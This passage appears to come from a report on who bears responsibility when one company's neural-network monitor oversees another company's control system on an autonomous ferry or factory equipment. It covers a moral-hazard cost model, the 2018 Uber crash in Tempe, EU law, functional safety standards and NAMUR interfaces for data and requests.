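Reviewers can then check, for each component, whether its guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true. For each connection, they check whether one component could meet its guarantee while the assumption that relies on it was still false. If so, the companies have to negotiate whether one will improve its component or the other will make do with a weaker guarantee.

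The example has no third-party monitor, but adding one makes Haugen's concern more precise. The motion planner's guarantee assumes that the positioning system carries out its instructions. Whenever the monitor stops the ferry, this assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply. The supplier's responsibility shrinks, but everyone can see by how much, and the supplier remains responsible for the rest of the crossing.

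Contracts could also cover the other accidents. The supplier could assume that the thruster control gets 6 milliseconds of processor time in every 10, and the integrator would have to guarantee that time. The monitor's developer could guarantee a miss rate for one named version of the navigation network. After an update, the guarantee would lapse until the developer had tested the new version.

DNV (2023) included modular claims in its recommended practices for industrial AI so that each company can assure its own part. In a presentation, Hafver (2025) listed modularity as DNV's answer to distributed responsibilities.

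The method depends on complete assumptions, which McGeorge and Glomsrud say require strong and objective knowledge of the technology. If nobody considered the heat from a monitor in the same cabinet, no contract mentions it, and the companies are again left to argue over responsibility. The evidence for the method comes mainly from the experience of its own developers. The contracts also don't specify who pays when a guarantee fails, so the parties need a separate commercial agreement.

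### Would suppliers build less robust systems?

Haugen also worried that a supplier might build a less robust control system if it knows that someone else's monitor will catch the failures, but left the question open. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

The following model is an invented illustration. A supplier chooses how much effort *e* to put into making the navigation system reliable. It minimises its yearly cost,

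*k* × *e* + *s* × *L* × *m* × *F*₀ × exp(−*e*).

The first term is the cost of the effort, and the second is the supplier's expected share of the losses from undetected failures.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *k* | Yearly cost of one unit of effort | €50,000 |
| *L* | Loss from one undetected failure | €10 million |
| *s* | Supplier's share of that loss | 50% |
| *F*₀ | Failures per year without any effort | 1 |
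| *m* | Share of failures that the monitor misses | 20%, or 100% without a monitor |

Each unit of effort cuts the failure rate by 63%. The supplier stops adding effort when another small amount would cost as much as it saves, which happens when

*k* = *s* × *L* × *m* × *F*₀ × exp(−*e*).

Dividing both sides by *s* × *L* gives

*m* × *F*₀ × exp(−*e*) = *k*/(*s* × *L*).

The left side is the rate of undetected failures. The right side does not contain *m*, so the monitor does not affect this rate.

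| | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Units of effort | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Yearly cost of the effort | €230,000 | €150,000 |
| Failures per year | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Undetected failures per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the monitor, the navigation system fails five times as often, but the monitor catches four fifths of the failures, so there are as many accidents as before. The supplier saves €80,000 a year, while the passengers get no extra safety and have to put up with false stops.

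The monitor can even make the ferry less safe. If the monitor's developer agrees to pay half of the supplier's share, *s* falls to 25% and the rate of undetected failures doubles to 0.02 a year. In this case, the weaker responsibility that Haugen feared leads to more accidents. The supplier may also trust the monitor too much. If it expects a miss rate of 20% but the true rate is 60%, it still allows 0.05 failures a year, and 0.03 of them go undetected, three times as many as without a monitor.

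These results depend on the strong assumptions that the supplier cares only about its own costs, knows or thinks it knows the miss rate, is free to choose any level of effort, and pays nothing for a failure that the monitor catches. They also depend on the miss rate staying the same when the navigation system changes, but in Guan and colleagues' robot simulation the miss rate changed.

The exact cancellation comes from assuming that each unit of effort cuts failures by the same percentage. If failures instead fell as *F*₀/(1 + *e*), so that each further unit of effort cut them by a smaller percentage, the same monitor would reduce undetected failures by about 55%. Under the original assumption, a monitor that missed fewer than 1% of failures would also reduce accidents, even though the supplier would then make no effort. The model therefore shows how a monitor's benefit could disappear, but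 not how often it does.

The most direct remedy is to require the navigation system to be safe enough on its own and to run its acceptance tests with the monitor disconnected. If the supplier has to keep failures at 0.01 a year without the monitor, adding the monitor reduces undetected failures to 0.002 a year. The ferry company can also insist that the supplier's share of any loss stays the same when someone adds a monitor.

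Another remedy is to charge the supplier for each failure the monitor catches. A charge of €1 million would reduce failures from 0.05 to about 0.028 a year, and undetected failures to about 0.006. A charge of €5 million, equal to the supplier's share of an accident, would restore the supplier's original effort. However, the supplier would have a reason to dispute every justified alarm and to give the monitor as little data as possible.

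### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own automated driving system in a Volvo XC90 and relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to monitor it. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as a second monitor from another company, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

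The NTSB's final report gives two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent braking commands. The ferry had similar problems of interference and authority.

The first public explanation was less specific. A preliminary report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018) said that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, concern about false alarms was the reason Uber's own software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency.

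Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

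Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In 17, the car braked and gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before hitting her. Volvo was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. But the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy or slowed considerably. Volvo's braking would therefore probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe.

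The two companies solved both problems. Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

The Uber case gives some support to the worry about suppliers' incentives. Uber did not design its software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered them. It also designed the software not to brake hard when doing so could lessen a collision but not prevent it. In both situations, Uber relied on the operator. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars.

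Uber overestimated this monitor as well. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, especially when failures are rare, and the operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But this is a single case, and the monitor was Uber's own employee. The software was also unfinished, and concern about false alarms explains part of its design. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how a supplier would respond to another company's neural network.

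### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not fault Volvo in any of its 19 findings.

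Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days on undisclosed terms (Vanian, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, 2018). A year later, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, in a letter that gives no further reasoning (Polk, 2019). The County Attorney returned the rest of the case to prosecutors in Maricopa County, who charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

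At the hearing, the defence argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put a single person in the car. The prosecution replied that the operator's one job was to watch the road. The NTSB's evidence supports both arguments. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, so the task was achievable that evening. But people cannot reliably stay attentive through hours of uneventful driving, and Uber rarely checked the recordings from the cameras it had pointed at its operators.

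The operator fits the description of a liability sink in part, as the only party to receive a criminal penalty. Uber, however, also paid a settlement and had to explain itself to investigators, and it had forbidden operators to use their phones. (The NTSB found that the operator was streaming a television show. The defence said that the operator was reading work messages on another phone.)

The car's logs were very helpful for establishing causes. Investigators could reconstruct what Uber's software had detected to within a tenth of a second, and they checked its record of the car's movements against data from Volvo's own control modules. The logs were less useful for judging the operator, because both the NTSB and Polk doubted that the video showed the road as a person in the driver's seat would have seen it.

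With Volvo's braking switched off, the boundary in this case was as clear as Haugen could want. Uber's software was driving, and Uber employed the person who monitored it. Even so, the employee received the criminal penalty. Keeping the outside system off also avoided any dispute about which company had controlled the brakes, but Herzberg would probably have had a good chance of surviving with it on. A ferry company that rejects a third-party monitor to keep responsibilities clear should consider the accidents the monitor might prevent.

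### When the classification society supplies the monitor

Haugen saw an advantage in classification societies both writing rules and verifying that ships comply with them. A supplier may refuse to give an outsider's monitor access to its system's internal data, but a society can make that access a condition of class.

If the society also supplies the monitor, the advantage becomes a conflict of interest. It could write an access rule that suits its own product, approve that product, and then accept the product's output as evidence about the ship. DNV describes itself as an independent provider of assurance that also sets industry standards and invents solutions. A supplier that loses a dispute over the output of the society's monitor has good reason to ask who checked the monitor, even though holding several roles does not show that a society has abused them.

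The conflict is sharpest after a missed failure, when the society would have to judge whether its own monitor should have reacted. If it found the monitor at fault, it might face claims for damages and would cast doubt on every other ship with the same monitor. It would therefore have an incentive to blame the supplier's navigation system instead. The society might also set the alarm threshold too low, because a missed failure would damage its reputation, while the ferry company would bear most of the cost of false stops.

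Haugen wanted an independent party to verify any monitor that a supplier builds for its own control system. The same reasoning applies to a society that builds a monitor and relies on it for classification, because the society is independent of the navigation system but not of the monitor.

According to Ryan and colleagues, Thompson would resolve conflicting responsibilities by giving them to different organisations. One society could class the ferry while another verified the monitor. Prosecutors did something similar after the Tempe crash. Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so it asked Polk's office in another county to decide whether to charge the company, and took the case back once Uber was no longer a potential defendant. The society could also publish its access requirements so that any developer's monitor can use them, which would remove some of the society's commercial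 advantage.

A cheaper option is to separate the departments within one society. Uber similarly moved operator training and operational safety into a new safety department after the crash. Separate departments would have some managerial independence but no financial independence, because the society that verifies the monitor would still earn money from selling it.

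## Duties under law, ship classification rules and safety standards

The companies involved with the ferry can divide only some of the responsibility among themselves, because statutes, class rules and safety standards already assign some tasks to particular parties. Most of these rules assume that one manufacturer buys parts, builds them into a product and sells it. They fit less well when an outsider adds a monitor to another company's control system three years after delivery.

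Several EU laws cover factories but not ships, so the next two invented examples are set in a factory. In the first, a robot arm has a controller from one company, and another company's neural network monitors the arm through cameras and stops it when a person comes too close. In the second, an outside developer's neural network monitors a pressure vessel in the next hall and shuts off the heating if it predicts a dangerous rise in pressure.

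### What makes a monitor high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves most of its technical duties for "high-risk" systems. A monitor is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that both falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body.

A part is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added that a part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

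An online verification agent easily meets this definition, even if it only monitors another system. The examples of safety functions in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* include detecting abnormal behaviour and supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The developer has some influence over the classification, because the intended purpose is whatever the instructions, technical documents and sales material state. For example, it could sell the robot's monitor as a tool for planning maintenance or saving electricity. The second half of the definition limits this influence, since an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its label. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count misses, false alarms and late outputs as failures.

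A monitor that only logs energy use but shares a computer with the controller is a harder case. Its memory traffic may delay a command even when the monitor works as designed. Its developer could argue that nothing has failed or malfunctioned, and the draft guidelines, which predate the July amendment, do not clearly settle the point. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

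### Which duties reach the ferry and the factory

The EU AI Act's duties differ sharply between the two sections of its Annex I. For products in Section A, the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider") must manage its risks, document its training data, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. The operator (the "deployer") must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

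Almost none of this applies directly to products in Section B, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when making rules under the separate law for each product. Marine equipment is in Section B, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows, and the July amendment moved machinery there too.

| Where the monitor runs | Product law | Provider duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
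| Ferry | Marine equipment (Section B), if the navigation system counts as such | None directly |
| Robot arm | Machinery (Section B) | None directly |
| Pressure vessel | Pressure equipment (Section A) | All, if the vessel needs outside assessment |
| Private yacht | Recreational craft (Section A) | All, if the yacht needs outside assessment |

The same neural network could thus carry heavy legal duties on a yacht and hardly any on a ferry full of passengers.

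A system can also be high-risk because of its field of use. This category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. Shipping is not on this list, so the ferry's monitor is not high-risk on this ground either.

The duties do not apply yet, even for the pressure vessel. The July amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, a year later than planned, and to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

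A type of monitor on the market before the start date can remain on sale without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. The amendment does not settle whether retraining a neural network is a significant change.

### Written agreements under Article 25

When several companies contribute to one high-risk system, Article 25 of the AI Act assigns responsibility largely according to whose name is on the product (European Commission, *Article 25*, consolidated text). The maker of the pressure vessel becomes the monitor's provider if it sells the monitor with the vessel under its own name, but the outside developer is the provider if it sells the monitor under its own name.

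The factory can become the provider too, for example by substantially modifying the monitor. The original developer then has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the factory access for testing, but may still protect its trade secrets.

The article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

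The article does not ensure that an outside developer of a monitor gets the data it needs from inside the control system. If the vessel's controller is itself a high-risk AI system and the monitor is a component of it, the monitor's developer must help the controller's supplier, not the other way round. If the monitor is the high-risk system, the controller's supplier has to help only if it supplies something for use in the monitor. A live feed of internal values might qualify as a service, but the article does not oblige the supplier to offer one.

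The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps somewhat by letting the user of a connected product, such as the factory or the ferry company, have the product's data passed to another company of its choice. But this right covers sensor readings and similar data, and generally not what software infers from them, so it is unlikely to extend to a neural network's activations.

### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving monitors

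The robot arm falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. The part must be sold separately, have a safety function and endanger people if it fails. A separately sold network that stops the arm meets all three conditions, but a network that only logs energy use does not, even if it slows the controller down.

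The Regulation requires six categories of product to be assessed by an outside body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists one of them as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers machines with such systems built in. A monitor with fixed rules is in neither category.

It is less clear whether a neural network with frozen weights is "self-evolving". In ordinary language it is not, because it stops changing before it is installed. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues for a wider reading, in which the network evolved during training and its behaviour in operation shows the result. Under that reading, most learned monitors would need outside assessment. The consultancy stands to gain if more companies need advice, but a developer who relies on the narrow reading takes the larger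 legal risk.

A machine's manufacturer must design it so that connecting another device does not create a hazard. The robot's supplier is therefore partly responsible for hazards caused by a faulty monitor, at least if the supplier provided a port for one. If the factory adds a monitor in a way that the robot's manufacturer did not plan, the factory can take on the manufacturer's duties for the changed machine. It does so if the addition creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and also requires changes to the existing safety controls. A network that can stop the arm could easily meet both conditions, but a camera on a tripod with its own computer probably would not.

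According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the move to Section B in principle spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union's list of the parts of the AI Act that they must reflect covers the technical requirements, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 25. Unless the Commission goes further than required, the robot's supplier and the monitor's developer will have no equivalent duty to make a written agreement.

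### Who pays under the new product liability rules

A new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injuries from defective products. According to Covington (2025), manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, and the rules now expressly cover AI and other software. The ferry's monitor is therefore a product in its own right, even if it is downloaded.

The makers of defective components are liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If a canoeist is injured and both the navigation system and the monitor were defective, the canoeist can claim the full amount from either company, which may then try to recover part of it from the other. A supplier also cannot reduce what it owes the canoeist by pointing out that someone else's monitor should have prevented the accident. Haugen's worry that a third-party monitor weakens the supplier's responsibility is therefore largely unfounded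 for injured people.

A miss rate agreed between the companies does not bind the canoeist either. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court could find that a monitor that misses one failure in five is defective even though its developer disclosed the figure, or it could accept that nobody expects a backup to be perfect. Until courts decide such cases, the developer cannot know which view they will take.

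Liability for a monitor's defects depends partly on when it is installed. If the shipyard fits the monitor, the yard is liable for the whole ferry, including any defect the monitor introduces. If the ferry company adds it later without the yard's consent, the yard is not liable for the monitor, and the ferry company may itself count as a manufacturer if the change is substantial. A yard or supplier that authorises an outsider's monitor may become liable for the monitor's defects, so it has a reason to refuse consent even when it has no engineering objection.

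Two features of the Directive help the injured person when both companies' software passed its tests but a command arrived late. First, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the one at fault. Second, the Directive introduces rules on access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions of a defect or of its causal link to the damage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company must then disprove it.

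Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for business. If a false stop leads to a collision with a cargo ship, an injured passenger can claim under it, but the owners of the two vessels must rely on contracts and other law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*), and the new rules cover products that reach the market from that date. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by early July, and twelve other states had draft laws when Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* was written. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the Directive directly against a company and has to rely on the older national law. If a ferry was delivered in 2025 and a monitor was added in 2028, the old rules would apply to the original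 navigation system and the new rules to the monitor.

### Approval of the ferry

The IMO's code for autonomous ships is voluntary and covers only cargo ships, so it imposes no binding duties on the ferry. DNV expected a mandatory version to take effect in 2032, but the same timetable had the voluntary code ready a year before the IMO adopted it.

Until then, the flag state decides. It can use an IMO circular on "alternatives and equivalents", under which an owner may depart from the usual rules by showing that a new design is at least as safe. Norway's maritime authority has published guidance for ships that operate partly or wholly without a crew. DNV's guideline for such ships builds on the IMO circular, and DNV supports both the flag state and the owner as a third-party verifier.

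This process places the burden of proof on the owner, or whoever else submits the concept. If the owner's safety argument relies on the monitor to catch some of the navigation system's failures, the flag state has to approve the monitor as well, and the monitor's developer will have to supply evidence. If the argument leaves the monitor out, the owner must show that the ferry is safe without it. This is harder but avoids the moral hazard.

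DNV also offers class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, called AROS. There are separate notations for navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Each includes a grade, from remote control through decision support and supervised autonomy to full autonomy, and shows whether control is on board, ashore or shared. A notation describes what the ship's functions can do and which requirements they meet, but does not establish which of two software companies is responsible for a late command.

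DNV's recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, comes closer to addressing that problem with its modular claims, but it is binding only if a contract or an authority requires it. For now, the most specific duties on board come from the IACS requirements for computer-based systems, which require suppliers to document and test their software and make the integrator responsible for the combined system.

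### How ISO 26262 divides the work

Car manufacturers have long bought safety-critical parts from other companies, and their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires a development interface agreement between customer and supplier. In it, the two companies each name a safety manager and record which safety activities each company will carry out, who is responsible for them, and what information and documents they will exchange. The supplier must also report anything that could prevent it from meeting the agreement.

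For the ferry, a development interface agreement could state who measures the control task's running time, who tests the monitor after an update and how much notice the supplier gives. It is also a natural place for points such as radar frequencies and braking priorities, which Uber and Volvo settled only after the Tempe crash.

However, the agreement is between a customer and a supplier, and the two software companies on the ferry are both suppliers to the integrator, which would sign a separate agreement with each. If the monitor needs the controller's deadlines, the integrator has to ask for them in one agreement and pass them on under the other. An integrator that does not know the monitor needs the deadlines will not ask for them.

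ISO 26262 also allows a company to develop a part without a particular vehicle in mind. The developer writes down its assumptions about the surrounding system, and whoever installs the part must check that those assumptions are true. This suits a monitor that its developer wants to sell for use on many ferries. The method works like DNV's assurance contracts and depends just as much on a complete list of assumptions.

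### Separation between control and protection

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes the system that controls a machine from the systems that protect people when control fails. A company may leave the control system outside the strict safety requirements only on certain conditions:

- It may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours for the control system.
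- It must identify the control system's foreseeable dangerous failures and allow for them when specifying the protection.
- The protection must be independent of the control system.

The ferry's navigation system, with one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, would satisfy the first condition. The monitor would then be the protection. A protective function that is needed less than once a year reaches the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels only if it fails in fewer than 10% of the cases in which it is needed. The ferry's monitor misses 20% of navigation failures, so it would not reach that level. To show with 95% confidence that an improved version misses fewer than 10%, the developer would need that version to detect 29 navigation failures in a row.

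The standard also prescribes how developers write and check the software, so a low miss rate is not enough. Its 2010 edition recommends diverse monitoring at levels 2 and 3. At level 4, the strictest, it highly recommends monitoring from a separate computer and makes no recommendation about a monitor on the same computer. It lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. That entry covers only fault correction, so it does not ban learned monitors, but a developer who uses a neural network has to justify it with little help from the standard.

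IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants such as the one with the pressure vessel. If the ordinary control system does not meet the safety standard, the protective system must be separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise it. The two may exchange data only if this does not compromise the protective system. The plant's owner may count a function within the control system as a layer of protection, but may not claim that it reduces risk by more than a factor of ten. A monitor that catches four failures in five reduces risk by a factor of five, so it could be useful as such a layer.

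Both standards aim to protect the safety system from the control system. Haugen feared that the monitor would disturb the control system. The standards deal with this less directly, by requiring the company to consider the hazards of the whole installation, including those a protective system creates when it acts wrongly.

### Learned monitors in functional safety

ISO and IEC addressed neural networks in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which classifies an AI component by how it is used. For the ferry's monitor, the usage levels would work out roughly as follows:

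| What the monitor does | Usage level |
|---|---|
| Stops the ferry on its own judgement | A1: part of a safety system, with automated decisions |
| Diagnoses faults for a safety system that decides by other means | A2: part of a safety system, without automated decisions |
| Keeps a log on a computer it shares with the controller | C: no safety function, but a possible indirect effect on one |
| Keeps a log on isolated hardware | D: no safety function and no effect on one |

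Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development. The difference between C and D is useful because it depends on whether the monitor is separated from the controller, not on the developer's stated purpose for it. A log-only monitor reaches level D only if someone has shown that it cannot disturb the controller.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A small, fixed model with a few inputs might belong in Class I. A network that interprets camera images belongs in Class II at best, and its developer has to argue that the chosen methods are adequate.

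One protective measure in ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a supervisor that keeps an AI component within safe limits and is preferably simple enough to verify by conventional means. ASTM F3269 uses the same arrangement, which is an awkward precedent for using a neural network as the supervisor. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC started a follow-up, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

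### Who must do what

| Rule | Supplier of the control system | Monitor's developer | Integrator or operator | When a monitor that only observes falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Section A products (from August 2028) | Agree in writing on information and access if it supplies something for the monitor | Meet the provider's duties if it sells a high-risk monitor under its own name | Follow instructions, oversee the system and keep logs; become the provider after a substantial modification | It has no safety purpose and its failure endangers nobody |
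| Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Ensure that connected devices create no hazard | Obtain outside assessment for a self-evolving safety component | Take on the manufacturer's duties after a substantial modification | It has no safety function |
| Product Liability Directive (products from 9 December 2026) | Compensate people injured by its defects, whoever else is liable | The same | The same, if it counts as a manufacturer | Never, if it is commercial software and a defect in it causes injury |
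| IACS requirements | Test and document its software | The same, for software on board | Answer for the combined system | Category I systems escape routine verification, but the society may ask for information |
| Flag-state approval | Supply evidence to the owner | Supply evidence if the safety argument relies on the monitor | Show that the ferry is at least as safe as a conventional one | The safety argument does not rely on it and it cannot affect other systems |
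| ISO 26262 | Carry out its share of the interface agreement | The same, or state its assumptions | Sign an agreement with each supplier and check the assumptions | It has no safety task and cannot interfere with parts that do |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | State the control system's failure rate and dangerous failures | Meet the integrity level claimed for the monitor | Analyse the hazards and keep protection independent | Nobody claims that it reduces risk, and it cannot disturb the protection |

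## A standard interface between control system and monitor

The laws and standards that apply to the ferry often oblige companies to exchange information, but they do not specify which data a navigation system must send to an outsider's monitor. Haugen suggested that classification societies could fill this gap by making an interface for outside monitors a condition of class. If the interface followed a standard, any developer's monitor could connect to it. Haugen asked for a clear definition of the monitor's role but did not otherwise describe the interface.

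### What the interface has to fix

The interface must define each signal, including its unit and reference point. Suppose the navigation system reports a canoe's distance from the radar antenna, and the monitor treats it as the distance from the bow, 8 metres further forward. The monitor then overestimates the remaining distance by 8 metres.

Each value also needs a timestamp showing when it was measured. At 6 knots, a position that is 200 milliseconds old is off by about 60 centimetres. If the two companies' clocks differ by a second, the monitor may combine the canoe's current position with a ferry position that is 3 metres off.

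The meaning of an alarm is harder to agree on. A danger score of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of a collision, or only that the situation looks worse than 80% of the training data. A usable definition would be the probability that the ferry comes within 5 metres of an obstacle in the next 20 seconds if the navigation system stays in control. The operator can check this in shadow mode, where about 80 of every 100 warnings at 80% should come true. The check becomes much harder once the monitor can stop the ferry, because the operator can't see what would have happened without the stop.

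The parties must also agree on what the monitor is allowed to do, from recording to stopping the ferry, where on the route it may do so, and what happens if it fails. If the monitor sends messages only when it detects danger, silence could mean either that the harbour is empty or that the monitor has crashed. It should therefore send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. If the ferry stops whenever the heartbeat does, a loose cable can cause a false intervention, but if it carries on, it sails without a monitor.

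Finally, the interface needs rules on how early the supplier announces software updates, what each side logs, and who may see the data.

### A reading on its way out of the plant

The most complete working model of such an interface comes from the process industry. NAMUR is a German association whose members, according to Semodia's *NAMUR Open Architecture*, are plant owners, manufacturers and academics. It wanted to make better use of the data in existing plants. Field devices such as pressure transmitters hold a lot of information that never reaches the control level, because nobody needed it there when the plants were built and bandwidth was expensive.

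NAMUR's solution leaves the control system as it is and adds a second communication channel beside it. *NE 175 is newly published* (NAMUR, 2020) lists four building blocks: a standard information model, a one-way "diode", a server that collects data from several sources, and a procedure for requests in the other direction. Because the second channel should have no effect on the control system, NAMUR considers it suitable for plants already in operation. A ferry company that adds a monitor three years after delivery also needs to leave the existing control system unaffected.

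Take the factory's pressure vessel, which an outside developer's neural network monitors. A transmitter measures 8.2 bar, and the reading reaches the network in four steps:

1. A gateway reads the value in the transmitter's own protocol. Beckhoff, which sells such a device, connects it to an independent second channel of a signal isolator.
2. The gateway converts the value and maps it onto the standard information model (NE 176), so that a pressure reading has the same form whoever made the transmitter.
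3. The gateway passes the value out of the control zone in one direction only, with no feedback (NE 177).
4. The neural network reads the value over OPC UA, a widely used industrial protocol. It has access only to the data it needs and cannot contact the transmitter.

NE 177 defines three security zones, one each for core process control, on-site monitoring and off-site monitoring. According to Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, NE 177 also sets out two protection profiles, Basic and Extended, for different levels of security.

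The one-way restriction applies only between the zones. In protocols such as Modbus, a device sends a value only on request, so the gateway and the transmitter exchange messages in both directions. A gateway that sends requests too often could still overload a slow device. A diode built in software can also be a weak barrier. One option is the version of OPC UA in which a server publishes data to subscribers, but *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a strictly one-way flow is difficult to enforce with it.

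### A request on its way in

If the neural network predicts a dangerous rise in pressure, it needs a way to change the heating. NAMUR covers this in NE 178, "verification of request" (2025). The table applies its six steps, as Zhao and colleagues describe them, to a request to reduce the vessel's heating by 30%. The details in the last column are invented.

| Step | Question or task | The request to reduce heating |
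|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who sent the request, and what may they change? | The monitor has a valid certificate and may change the heating |
| Request verification | Is the request complete and valid? | It names a parameter, a change and a priority |
| Mapping | Which settings in the plant does it affect? | "Heating" means the set point of heater 201 |
| Propagation | Hold the request in a queue until its turn | It waits behind requests with a higher priority |
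| Acceptance | Is the equipment ready for the change? | The heater accepts remote commands, and the required person is on site |
| Mapping verification | Are the resulting values plausible? | 30% less than the current 80% is 56%, within the permitted 40% to 90% |

A request that fails one step does not go on to the next, and the system carries out each request in full or not at all. The plant's owner sets the rules for these checks. Because requests are checked against fixed rules, the monitor's developer does not need to know how the control system works internally, and the control system's supplier does not need to trust the neural network.

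Zhao and colleagues ran all six steps on a single industrial computer connected to a laboratory plant. They sent one valid request, which set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute, and tested seven faults:

- an unknown sender
- an operator without the necessary rights
- a missing description
- an unknown type of request
- an empty queue
- the absence of a required person
- a value outside the permitted range

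The system handled all eight cases correctly. This shows that the checks work, but each fault had only one case, which is too few to measure reliability. Operators triggered the requests by hand, and the tests covered correctness rather than speed. Zhao and colleagues note that industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice and that most implementations are proprietary products from companies such as ABB and Emerson.

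Their design exempts an optimisation program installed on the gateway itself from the first step, because only the system's manager can install it there. If the factory ran a third party's neural network there as a monitor, the network would skip that step too, and a check of its rights could not stop a later fault in it.

### Pakala and Diedrich's water tank

NE 178 leaves open how engineers should divide the steps among programs. Pakala and Diedrich (2025), in *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept*, modelled the procedure as an exchange between separate programs and demonstrated it on a water tank. As Pakala and Diedrich explained in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, an earlier conference paper based on the draft of NE 178, the model has three actors:

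| Actor | Task |
|---|---|
| Request issuer | Asks for a change in general terms |
| Verification server | Checks who is asking and whether they may, then translates the request into a change to a particular device |
| Automation server | Finds the right variable in the control system, checks the state of the plant and makes the change |

The tank has an inlet valve and an outlet valve, and a controller keeps the water between a minimum and a maximum level. The issuer may only request that the inlet be opened or closed. In the demonstration, it requests closure because of an outside problem with the water supply. The verification server translates this into "close valve 0041". The automation server then reads the water level and rejects the request if the level is below the midpoint. With limits of 20 and 100 centimetres, for example, it would accept the request at 70 centimetres and reject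 it at 50.

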